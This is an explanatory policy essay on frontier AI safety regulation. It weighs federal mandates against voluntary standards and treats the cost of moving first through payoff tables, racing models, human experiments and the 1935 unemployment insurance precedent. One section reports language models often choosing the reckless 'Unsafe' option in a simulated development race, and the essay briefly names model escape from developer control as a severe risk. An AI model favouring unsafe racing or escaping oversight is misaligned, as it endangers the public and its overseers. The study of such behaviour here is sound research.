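# Federal mandates and voluntary standards for frontier AI safety when moving first is costly

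## Why moving first on AI safety can cost a developer or a state

Frontier AI safety standards are rules about how companies test, guard and release the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They address severe risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Companies wrote some of these rules for themselves, and legislatures have enacted others. Following either kind costs money and takes time, so a company or government that adopts one before its rivals may lose business to them. Supporters of a binding national rule often begin with this concern. Congress heard a similar argument in 1935, when supporters of a federal unemployment insurance law argued partly that states were afraid to tax their own employers before their neighbours did.

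### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains models of this kind. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and California set one in 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to its text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five.

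A voluntary standard is a safety rule that a developer sets or accepts for itself and may drop without legal penalty. The usual example is a safety framework, a developer's published plan for finding and limiting the severe risks of its models. A mandate is a legal duty, backed by penalties, that applies to every developer in a government's jurisdiction. A safety framework can be voluntary or required by law. The major developers were already publishing frameworks when SB 53 passed, but California's legislature found that some did not report consistently or fully enough, and it made publication compulsory for developers above a revenue threshold.

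Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can do this expressly, or courts can infer the intention from a statute's structure and purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019). Floor preemption removes weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in place. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states set tougher pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. Ceiling preemption also removes stricter state rules on the same matter. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, comes close to a ceiling because it would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026, one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that turns the clause into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's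 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Two kinds of first mover

A first mover, in this debate, is the developer or government that adopts a costly safety standard before its rivals do. (Business writers use the phrase for the company that reaches a market first, which is nearly the opposite.)

In a race to the bottom, rival developers lower their safety standards because each fears losing business to the others. Alex Bores gives a hypothetical example in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. Company A spends six months on safety testing, but Company B spends three and launches first, so A loses market share. In the next cycle A cuts its own testing to three months, then two, then one. Bores, who sponsored the New York bill he is defending, writes that labs are already shortening their safety evaluations, but he gives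 no figures.

A state that regulates AI strictly may lose developers, along with their jobs and tax payments, to a state that does not. *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, an opinion piece in the student-run Stanford Review, predicts a race to the bottom among states for this reason. A Fortune commentary on the same state laws, *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), argues instead that the states that have acted are becoming de facto national standard-setters. Both pieces are advocacy, and neither establishes how often AI companies actually move.

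Developers and states have different fears about moving first, and these call for different remedies. A law that covers every developer selling in a market helps a developer that fears losing ground to competitors, and a single large state might be able to impose one alone. A state that fears losing companies to its neighbours needs a federal rule. Neither kind of law helps a country that fears losing its lead to a foreign competitor.

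### What a standard can cost a developer

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe several ways that responsible development can put a company at a disadvantage. The most obvious is delay. A company that reaches the market early can lock in customers and secure scarce data, hardware and researchers, and careful testing shortens that lead. Testing also takes researchers and computing power that could have gone into the company's next model. Some safeguards make the product worse, as a speed limit does for a self-driving car. A careful developer will also turn some customers away, for instance by declining to build a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties.

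Audits add a further cost. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that the developer pays its own auditor under the Illinois frontier AI law. Developers also have no established AI auditing profession to hire from. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that one proposed federal framework relies on private assessors, whom somebody would have to organise from scratch.

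The size of these costs is uncertain, especially the cost of delay. Askell and colleagues concede that companies entering a market late often do better than the pioneer, because they can learn from its mistakes and copy its research. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios. A Lawfare article goes further, arguing that AI products show few of the network effects that would let an early leader keep its market. If that is right, a few months of extra testing may cost a developer less than its executives fear.

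### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two developers each earn 10, and a safety standard costs 3 to follow. A developer that follows it alone loses 4 in sales to its rival. If either developer skips the standard, both bear an expected accident loss, L, because a disaster at one company would expose both to lawsuits, public anger and emergency regulation.

| What the developers do | Payoffs when L = 5 | Payoffs when L = 8 |
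|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 7 each | 7 each |
| Both skip | 5 each | 2 each |
| Only one complies | skipper 9, complier −2 | skipper 6, complier −5 |

When L = 5, a developer that expects its rival to comply gets 7 by complying and 9 by skipping. If it expects its rival to skip, it gets −2 by complying and 5 by skipping. Skipping is better in either case, so both developers skip and get 5 each, when they could have had 7 each by complying. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and trust does not help, because a developer that knew for certain that its rival would comply would still skip.

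If L rises to 8, a developer whose rival complies gets 7 by complying and only 6 by skipping, so it complies. If the rival skips, skipping is better (2 against −5). Mutual compliance holds as long as each developer trusts the other to comply. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each chase a hare if they expect the other to leave.

Complying always costs a developer 7 more than skipping. The standard costs 3, and the developer also misses out on 4 in sales, which a complying rival keeps or a skipping rival takes. Complying avoids the loss L only if the rival complies too. If p is the probability that the developer assigns to its rival complying, then complying is the better choice when p × L is greater than 7. At L = 8, p has to exceed seven-eighths, which is a lot of confidence to place in a competitor. When L is below 7, skipping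 is better even if the developer is certain that its rival will comply. When L is below 3, the two developers would not even want a joint agreement, since each does better when both skip than when both comply.

Askell and colleagues observe that anything that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma also solves a Stag Hunt, but not the reverse. They add that real races run over many rounds, in which a company that cheats can expect retaliation, so a single-round example like this one tends to be too pessimistic. They acknowledge, though, that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which also models a race, finds that individual and group interests conflict only under some conditions.

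A lone complier does badly in both columns of the table, so a lab's reluctance to slow down alone doesn't show which game it is in. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would still skip once it was sure that the others would comply, and it faces a problem of trust if it would not. In public debate people tend to assume the dilemma, which is the harder game. In July 2026 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's conditions for a pause sound more like a problem of trust. The leading labs would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns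 AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic means it.

The distinction matters because a problem of trust has easier remedies. One is a conditional commitment, a law or pledge that takes effect or is relaxed depending on what rivals do. At L = 8, two developers that can check on each other could exchange such pledges and keep them, but at L = 5 each would gain by breaking its pledge as soon as the other had complied, unless it feared the consequences in later rounds. Even the easier remedy faces a legal obstacle in the United States. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from coordinating on safety at all.

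### What a fine changes

With L = 5 again, a government could fine any developer that skips. If the rival complies, skipping now brings 9 minus the fine, so a fine above 2 makes complying the better choice and sustains mutual compliance. If the rival skips, complying brings −2 and skipping brings 5 minus the fine, so the fine has to exceed 7 for complying to be better. Above 7, complying is best whatever the rival does. Between 2 and 7, the dilemma becomes a problem of trust, because each developer does best by matching its rival. With a fine of 4, for example, a developer should comply only if it is more than 60 percent confident that its rival will comply.

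Deterrence depends on the expected fine, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If regulators catch only half of the developers that skip safety measures, a penalty of 4 deters them about as much as a certain penalty of 2.

SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, whereas the fine of 2 in the example is a fifth of what a developer earns. The comparison is rough, because publishing a framework costs far less than the 3 in the example and penalties for multiple violations can add up. A bigger difference is that California penalises developers for failing to publish or transmit the required documents, making false statements, or breaking their own frameworks, so a developer can comply by writing an undemanding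 framework and following it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the lack of any law requiring a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

### Five conditions

Changing one number or assumption at a time in the example yields five questions to put to any proposed standard.

1. What does moving first cost? Suppose that a lone complier lost no sales. At L = 5 the dilemma would then become a problem of trust, and 60 percent confidence in the rival would be enough. A high cost favours a mandate. A low one favours voluntary action, and so do customers who will pay more for a safer product.

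2. Can business escape the rule? A fine can bite no harder than the cost of getting away from it. If a developer can move out of reach for 1, a fine of 10 works like a fine of 1. Easy escape from a state is a reason for a federal mandate, while a state whose rule is hard to escape can go first without one. Bores points out that New York put cybersecurity duties on financial firms in 2017 and data security duties on other businesses in 2019, and that Wall Street stayed. But the 2019 law covers any business that handles New Yorkers' information, so moving to Delaware would not have helped. His example is better evidence for tying a rule to customers than for the view that companies never leave. Askell and colleagues think AI companies can generally relocate easily, across national borders too.

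3. Who gets the benefit? L counts only the developers' own losses. Imagine an accident that costs the public 100 in expectation and each developer 2. Both developers then prefer skipping together (8 each) to complying together (7 each), and no pledge between them will protect anyone else. Liability law can shift some of the loss back onto them, though a company cannot pay out more than it has. Benefits that go mostly to outsiders favour a mandate. Where the developer itself gains, it has a reason to act without one.

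4. Would a mandate bind every rival that matters? Suppose that at L = 5 a fine above 7 reaches only one of the two. That developer complies and gets −2, its rival gets 9, and the expected accident loss falls on both anyway. If the answer is yes, a mandate can do what no single developer can. If it is no, the case for one weakens and the case for an agreement with the missing rival grows. The example is harsh on this point, since it assumes that one careless developer spoils everything. If each additional complier lowers the risk a little, a partial mandate does some good.

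5. Can the standard be written down and checked? Regulators can punish only what they can detect. Bullock expects that auditors whom developers choose and pay will compete to be the least trouble, and he describes the framework that Elon Musk's company xAI published under SB 53 as bare-bones. A standard that inspectors can check favours a mandate, although the same checks would also help rivals trust one another's voluntary promises. Where nobody can yet write the standard down, the better course is to let developers experiment, perhaps with a duty to disclose what they do.

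The questions about cost, escape and benefit help show whether an industry needs a mandate. Whether the mandate would work depends partly on its reach and on whether compliance can be checked, so an industry can badly need a mandate that is unlikely to work.

### The presumption against a mandate

Many people would put the burden of proof on whoever wants the mandate, and they have good reasons. The example assumes that the standard works. If it does not, every developer loses 3 and gains nothing, and the law forbids any of them to stop complying. Askell and colleagues, who are generally sympathetic to regulation, warn that a badly designed rule can discourage innovation and even increase the danger to the public. They also doubt that regulators or companies can yet measure a given system's risks well. SB 53 partly addresses these problems by requiring an annual review, beginning by 2027,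 of whom the act should cover, but the reviewers can only recommend changes.

A mandate can also protect the companies that already lead. A compliance cost of 3 is bearable for a developer that earns 10 but ruinous for one that earns 4, so an established developer may have selfish reasons to welcome the rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued at a December 2026 panel that inconsistent state requirements fall especially hard on smaller businesses. He concluded that the country needs one national standard, but compliance costs can burden small firms under a national rule too. Thresholds can reduce this burden. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a start-up that trains its models with well under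 10^26 operations has no obligations under SB 53.

States can also lose the chance to experiment if federal law overrides their own. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" and objected to a federal proposal that would suspend some state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. OpenAI wants a federal framework, but its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* credits the states with developing and testing many of the ideas behind it. Fiefia objects to preemption, not to mandates in general, and his own bill would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. States could still try stricter rules if federal law set only a minimum standard, but not if it set a maximum.

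The presumption deserves more weight for some duties than for others. A duty to report the theft of a model is fairly easy to write and hard to get badly wrong. A duty to run a fixed set of tests before release is riskier, because the tests may miss dangers that emerge later, and a legislature will usually take longer than a developer to correct the mistake.

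## What models and experiments say about racing

The two-developer example gave each company a single choice and used invented payoffs. Researchers have built fuller models in which developers can watch each other, change course or compete for a prize. They have also run experiments that put people and language models through a simplified race. The fuller models give different results on how far developers can restrain themselves without a law. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about how many rivals there are, what each can see of the others, and how much a developer itself loses when something goes wrong.

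### Early models

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where a team can improve its chances of finishing first by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams or making them more hostile to one another can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) classes this model as a static game, in which developers decide only once. This helps explain the result about information, because a team that discovers it is in a close race can cut its safety margin but has no later round in which to reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one.

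In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), The Anh Han and several co-authors simulated populations of developers that copy successful strategies. They compared two ways of punishing risky development. In the first, a regulator punishes every developer that takes risks, which sometimes suppresses fast work that would have benefited society. In the second, developers choose whether to sign a safety pledge, and only those that sign and then break it are punished. The second led to good outcomes in the short races they modelled, whether other developers or an institution did the punishing.

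These pledges fall between a voluntary standard and a mandate, because signing is optional but signatories face a penalty if they break their word. The method also doesn't fit frontier AI well. It models imitation in a large population, which is a reasonable way to describe how habits spread among thousands of firms but is less suited to five companies with large strategy departments.

### When two developers can pace themselves

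Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, ask when two profit-maximising developers would slow down without government involvement. Each developer picks a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the running total of its past speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate g. Because g is less than 1, the capability of a developer that keeps racing will overtake the threshold.

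The more capable developer sets the frontier. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, no disaster can happen. Above the threshold, one can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) may grow as the frontier moves further above it. If development pauses, models that are already too capable remain dangerous until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits, whichever of them caused it.

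Until then, a developer with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α measures how much a developer gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both earn more when they advance together. Developers discount future profits at a rate r.

Pacing means keeping the frontier at the threshold once it gets there. Whether pacing can last depends on Fudenberg and Koh's "effective hazard", a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onwards. The middle column below uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the values from one of their worked cases.

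| Effective hazard | In the worked case | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff compares two developers that race together with two that pace together. Racing raises both companies' profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β), so pacing together is better only if the hazard outweighs that extra growth. The upper cutoff concerns a developer whose rival will race no matter what. Slowing down alone lowers the developer's growth by (1 − g)α, because the rival doesn't also slow down and offset part of the loss. If the hazard exceeds that amount, a leader gains from slowing down alone for a while, so permanent racing can't be an equilibrium.

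In the racing-only region, neither developer would want an agreement that slowed both of them down. The same is true in the two-developer example when the expected accident loss is small. The case for a mandate there has to rest on harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh leave such harm out of the developers' payoffs, but note that developers who took some of it into account would pace more readily.

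In the middle region, the problem is trust. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two developers who are level at the threshold each get 0.40 by pacing forever and about 0.34 by racing forever (both per unit of initial profit). But a developer with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, against 0.3448 if it races at once. This small difference is enough to stop a profit-maximiser from slowing down first. Both developers can keep to the slower speed if each expects the other to pace for as long as it does, and to race forever after any breach.

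Faster safety research, a greater hazard and more patient developers all make pacing easier to sustain. But if the threshold starts far behind the frontier, a leader will keep racing even when its rival is willing to pace, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining exposed to disaster in the meantime. So developers who would accept a pause early on may refuse one later.

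Fudenberg and Koh do not say which region the AI industry is in. They also assume, optimistically, that both developers know exactly where the safety threshold lies. In practice, both could mistakenly believe they were still below it.

### Why hidden capabilities make restraint harder

So far each developer has seen what the other is doing as it happens. Real companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a capability and deploying it. The capability becomes visible to a rival, and starts to bring in profit and create risk, only at deployment. A developer that breaks its word can therefore race unseen for a period L and build a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can race too once it finds out, but it never closes the gap.

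In the middle region, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, their formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.61 units of time (the units have no calendar meaning). With a longer lag, both developers would still prefer 0.40 from pacing to 0.34 from racing, but each would gain by cheating before the other noticed. Secrecy alone therefore turns the problem of trust into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

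This is a reason to want outside evaluators inside the companies. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an organisation such as METR, which tests frontier models, could track internal research and shorten or remove the lag. That would help only in the middle region, because developers race when the hazard is low and can pace when it is high enough, whatever the lag.

It also suggests that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's warning about information applies when a developer can only choose how much safety work to skip. Knowing that a rival is close behind can then be dangerous, but it supports restraint if the developer can make its future conduct depend on what it sees.

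### One developer's restraint against a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up developers. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. If development is slower, safety knowledge is more advanced when each level of capability arrives, but developers also spend more months at each level.

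Two forces push the three developers to hurry. The first is competition for commercial leadership, in which arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three, but each developer counts only its own third of the hazard that its speed adds.

Gan measures the combined effect by calculating how much a month's delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard before a developer accepted it. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for every developer to maximise their joint payoff, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points, equal to the monthly discount rate. The hazard externality triples this to 0.75 points, and the contest adds another 7.5, so a racing developer would need a reduction of about 8.3 points to accept the delay.

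| What the developers do | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One all but stops, the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs by developer | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
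| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When one developer adopts the research share that a common rule would set, it achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Gan takes this as evidence that unilateral restraint does little. The result could also be read as a single company taking 18 percentage points off the chance of catastrophe, which is a lot, though at a commercial price that few boards would accept. Its rivals also slow down in this scenario, from 50 to 35 percent, whereas people who object to moving first usually expect rivals to speed up. For small changes in speed, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each developer would keep anyway, and speed up if it is small.

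The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are its own judgments. He also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model produces the figures on the other side of the comparison, the 69 months and the 6 percent. Gan presents the whole exercise as an illustrative scenario.

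These results depend on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, so there is much less to gain. The relative importance of the contest and the hazard externality also changes. In the 75 percent case, removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 percent if it is removed after the hazard externality. The average is 65 percent. In the 25 percent case the average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality matters more. Below about 11.8 percent the model cannot be calibrated, because no strength of contest makes developers settle on the assumed 50 percent. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe run from 5 to 10 percent. He reasonably argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these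 general estimates, but his baseline offers no support to someone who puts even that risk at 10 percent.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. This follows from his assumption that developers choose only once, and he acknowledges that strategies which respond to rivals over time could change his results. Fudenberg and Koh let developers retaliate, which is sometimes enough to sustain a pledge. The two papers differ on whether developers can restrain themselves mainly because they make different assumptions about what a developer can see and do after the race has started.

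Gan's model contains one way to slow the race without a rule on speed. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would move the whole industry's frontier. Both forces driving the race would disappear, and developers would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of the model.

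### What the model implies for the White House accord

Gan applies his model to the accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies voluntarily accepted internal safety controls and outside audits. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still spend as much as it likes on capability research. The reward for arriving first is unchanged, so the developers in the model keep racing at 50 percent.

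The audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to do more safety work. In the model, if every developer raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, even though developers respond by racing harder and put all of the remaining 75 percent into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed lowers the chance to 4.1 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit.

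Turning the accord into law would not change this, because a binding duty to run audits does not limit speed. More generally, a mandate can bind every rival and still leave the race going if it regulates something other than speed. But Gan does not model how well the controls and audits work, or what would happen if an auditor could delay a dangerous model. An auditor with that power would affect speed as well as safety.

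### Quality standards and waiting periods

A government that wants to affect release timing could require an AI model to meet a safety standard before release or impose a waiting period. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares these policies in a setting where two developers each decide when to release an AI model that gets better and safer the longer they work on it. Whoever releases first takes the larger share of the market, so each wants to release just before the other. In Qi's example, if the first mover takes 70 percent of the market, both release at time 0.38. A monopolist would wait until 2.40, and the best date for society is 2.64.

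A minimum quality standard solves the problem if the regulator sets it at the level that a model reaches at 2.64. Nobody can then gain by releasing a worse model early, because the standard forbids it. Qi warns that a standard regulators cannot define precisely may in practice act as a delay.

In the preprint, Qi finds that a fixed delay before release makes models worse if developers must declare a model finished and freeze it before the wait begins. Developers respond by declaring the model finished earlier, by exactly the length of the wait, so they release on the same date as before. Qi also finds that the delay would make the model better if developers could keep improving it while they waited.

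The step in Qi's argument that makes delays backfire looks mistaken. In Qi's payoff formula, a fixed wait postpones both developers' income by the same amount, whichever declares first. It shrinks both payoffs in the same proportion, so neither developer gains a new reason to declare earlier. On those payoffs both would finish at 0.38, as they did without the rule, and release the same model later. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Qi marks it "preliminary and incomplete". The argument for quality standards does not rely on that step, but it does assume that longer development makes a model safer. That may be true of a chatbot that gives bad advice, but Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan, worry about models that become more dangerous as they become more capable. A standard that applies only at release would also not prevent a disaster inside the company before then.

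Qi also finds that voluntary commitments do almost as well as the ideal standard if they are credible, which in the formal argument means that a developer cannot release before the date it promised. Such a promise is closer to a contract or a law than to a voluntary standard. Promises that a developer can break have no effect in the model.

### More rivals

In most of the models, extra competitors make a race worse. In Gan's model, two developers spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research, the takeoff lasts nearly 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five developers, the share spent on research rises to the maximum of 95 percent, the takeoff shortens to under 15 months and the chance of catastrophe reaches 81 percent. In Qi's model, developers also release earlier as their number grows, though each newcomer makes less difference than the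 last. Both results arise partly because the models divide the rewards so that an extra rival leaves less for a developer that doesn't come first.

For his figures, Gan assumes that the total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own hazard, developers may slow down a little in response, but total risk still rises with the number of developers in all the cases he calculates, from one to five.

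This puts safety policy at odds with competition policy, which normally encourages new entrants. It also means a mandate could reduce racing if its compliance costs drove out small developers.

### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of these ideas on people. They paired participants online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize.

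Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum probability at 60 percent for some pairs and 90 percent for others, and later added a group at 10 percent. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis used 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

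The experimenters had registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. Players chose Unsafe about as often at 90 percent as at 60, and players who disliked risk in a separate test were no more careful in the race. The first result is striking given the payoffs. In a race of average length (nine rounds), two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each at the 10 percent level, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent.

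The rules of the game may explain part of it. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize, and even at the 90 percent level it brings only a 10 percent chance of losing everything. Playing Unsafe constantly is much riskier. A penalty that grows with the number of violations is similarly weak against a company that needs only one violation to win the market.

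The title's claim about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis and has weak support. Among players where both sides had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with roughly 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the regression leaves out the player's opening move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated association is in the opposite direction. In a simpler regression that does not separate players by their previous moves, players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe slightly more.

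There is better evidence that the opponent's last move influenced players. Their odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high after their opponent had chosen it. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, however, the effect is smaller and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). If the effect is real, it fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where developers do best by matching each other.

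Every participant faced one rival under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas a serious AI accident would hurt careful developers too. Participants could not sign pledges, inspect their rivals or be fined. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend testing such measures next, which would provide more direct evidence on whether a mandate is necessary.

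The 10 percent group is harder to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added it after seeing that players did not behave as their original model predicted. Players in this group differed significantly from those in both other groups. The signs of the test statistics imply that they chose Unsafe more often, but according to a caption in the paper, they chose it less often.

### How language models play it

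In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same race to language models. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors, so the study is an extension by partly the same team, not an independent check. The comparison with people used seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 60 recorded runs for each.

The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, the rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54 percent. But individual people ranged from very cautious to very reckless, while most of the models each stayed within a narrow range.

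Pham and colleagues also report predictions for this game from an evolutionary simulation of the kind Han uses. In its main setting, Unsafe play stays at 98 percent when the maximum risk is 60 percent and falls to 2 percent when the risk is 90 percent. Human players showed no such drop. Fernández Domingos and Han get closer to the human results by assuming that players imitate success only weakly and often switch strategy at random. This is a reason to be cautious about policy conclusions from the earlier simulations, including the one about sanctioned pledges, if they depend on developers responding sharply to payoffs.

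Falling behind had no consistent effect on the language models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 percent) than when leading (63 percent). Adding players did not steadily raise or lower the rate of Unsafe play either, so these races do not confirm the formal models' predictions about the number of rivals.

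It is also unclear how well the players understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. Giving it the arithmetic for the current round raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52 to 61 percent, although the rules had not changed.

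## Unemployment insurance and the federal tax of 1935

In the early 1930s, American states faced a choice over unemployment insurance similar to the one that companies, or people playing them, face in these models and experiments. The insurance paid benefits to people who lost their jobs and was funded mainly by a tax on employers' payrolls. A state that introduced the tax alone raised costs for its own factories but not for their competitors elsewhere. In the Social Security Act of 1935, Congress imposed a federal payroll tax and excused employers from most of it if they paid into a state programme. By the end of 1937, every state had a programme.

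### Twenty years of failed bills

Massachusetts legislators introduced the first American unemployment insurance bill in 1916, but it never came to a vote. The economist John Commons drafted the next one for Wisconsin, where it came within one vote of passing in 1921. Supporters reintroduced it in every session for ten years but never came as close again.

The Depression produced many more attempts to pass state unemployment insurance laws. In *An Historical Account of Unemployment Insurance in the Social Security Act*, Witte counted bills in 17 states in 1931, 65 bills in 24 states in 1933, and 21 bills in five states in 1934. Eleven states had commissions studying the subject in 1933 and 1934, and ten of the commissions reported in favour. Eight times in those two years, one chamber of a legislature passed a bill and the other did not.

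Only Wisconsin enacted a law, in early 1932, and it did not start operating until July 1934. Each employer built up a reserve for its own workers, who could not draw on another employer's. Once the reserve was large enough, the employer paid a lower rate or nothing. Edwin Witte, a Wisconsin economist who directed the staff work behind the federal bill, called this "a very meagre law" in *Major Issues in Unemployment Compensation* (1935). A state could therefore go first, but Wisconsin did so with a law that limited what employers had to pay.

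Companies could also insure their workers without a law requiring it. A Senate subcommittee recommended this after an investigation that began in 1928, and called compulsory insurance premature. By 1935 the country had about twenty voluntary plans.

### Why the states held back

Nearly all supporters of the federal bill said that fear of interstate competition kept states from legislating. President Roosevelt's Committee on Economic Security, a group of cabinet members and other senior officials set up to design the programme, reported in January 1935 that few states would legislate while businesses in other states could profit from having no such law. Paul Douglas, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the same argument in a memorandum that a senator placed in the record of the U.S. Senate's *Economic Security Act* hearings that February. Witte later wrote that the fear of competition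 came up in every state and "overshadowed all others" as a cause of failure. The Committee on Economic Security's *Social Security In America* also ranks it first among many causes.

These four accounts are not independent. Witte was executive director of the committee, whose book follows his article closely, in places almost word for word. Douglas had campaigned for unemployment insurance for at least fifteen years. All of them wanted Congress to act, and interstate competition was the best reason for it to do so. They also had no way to measure how much business a state would lose, because no state had yet run a programme for long enough.

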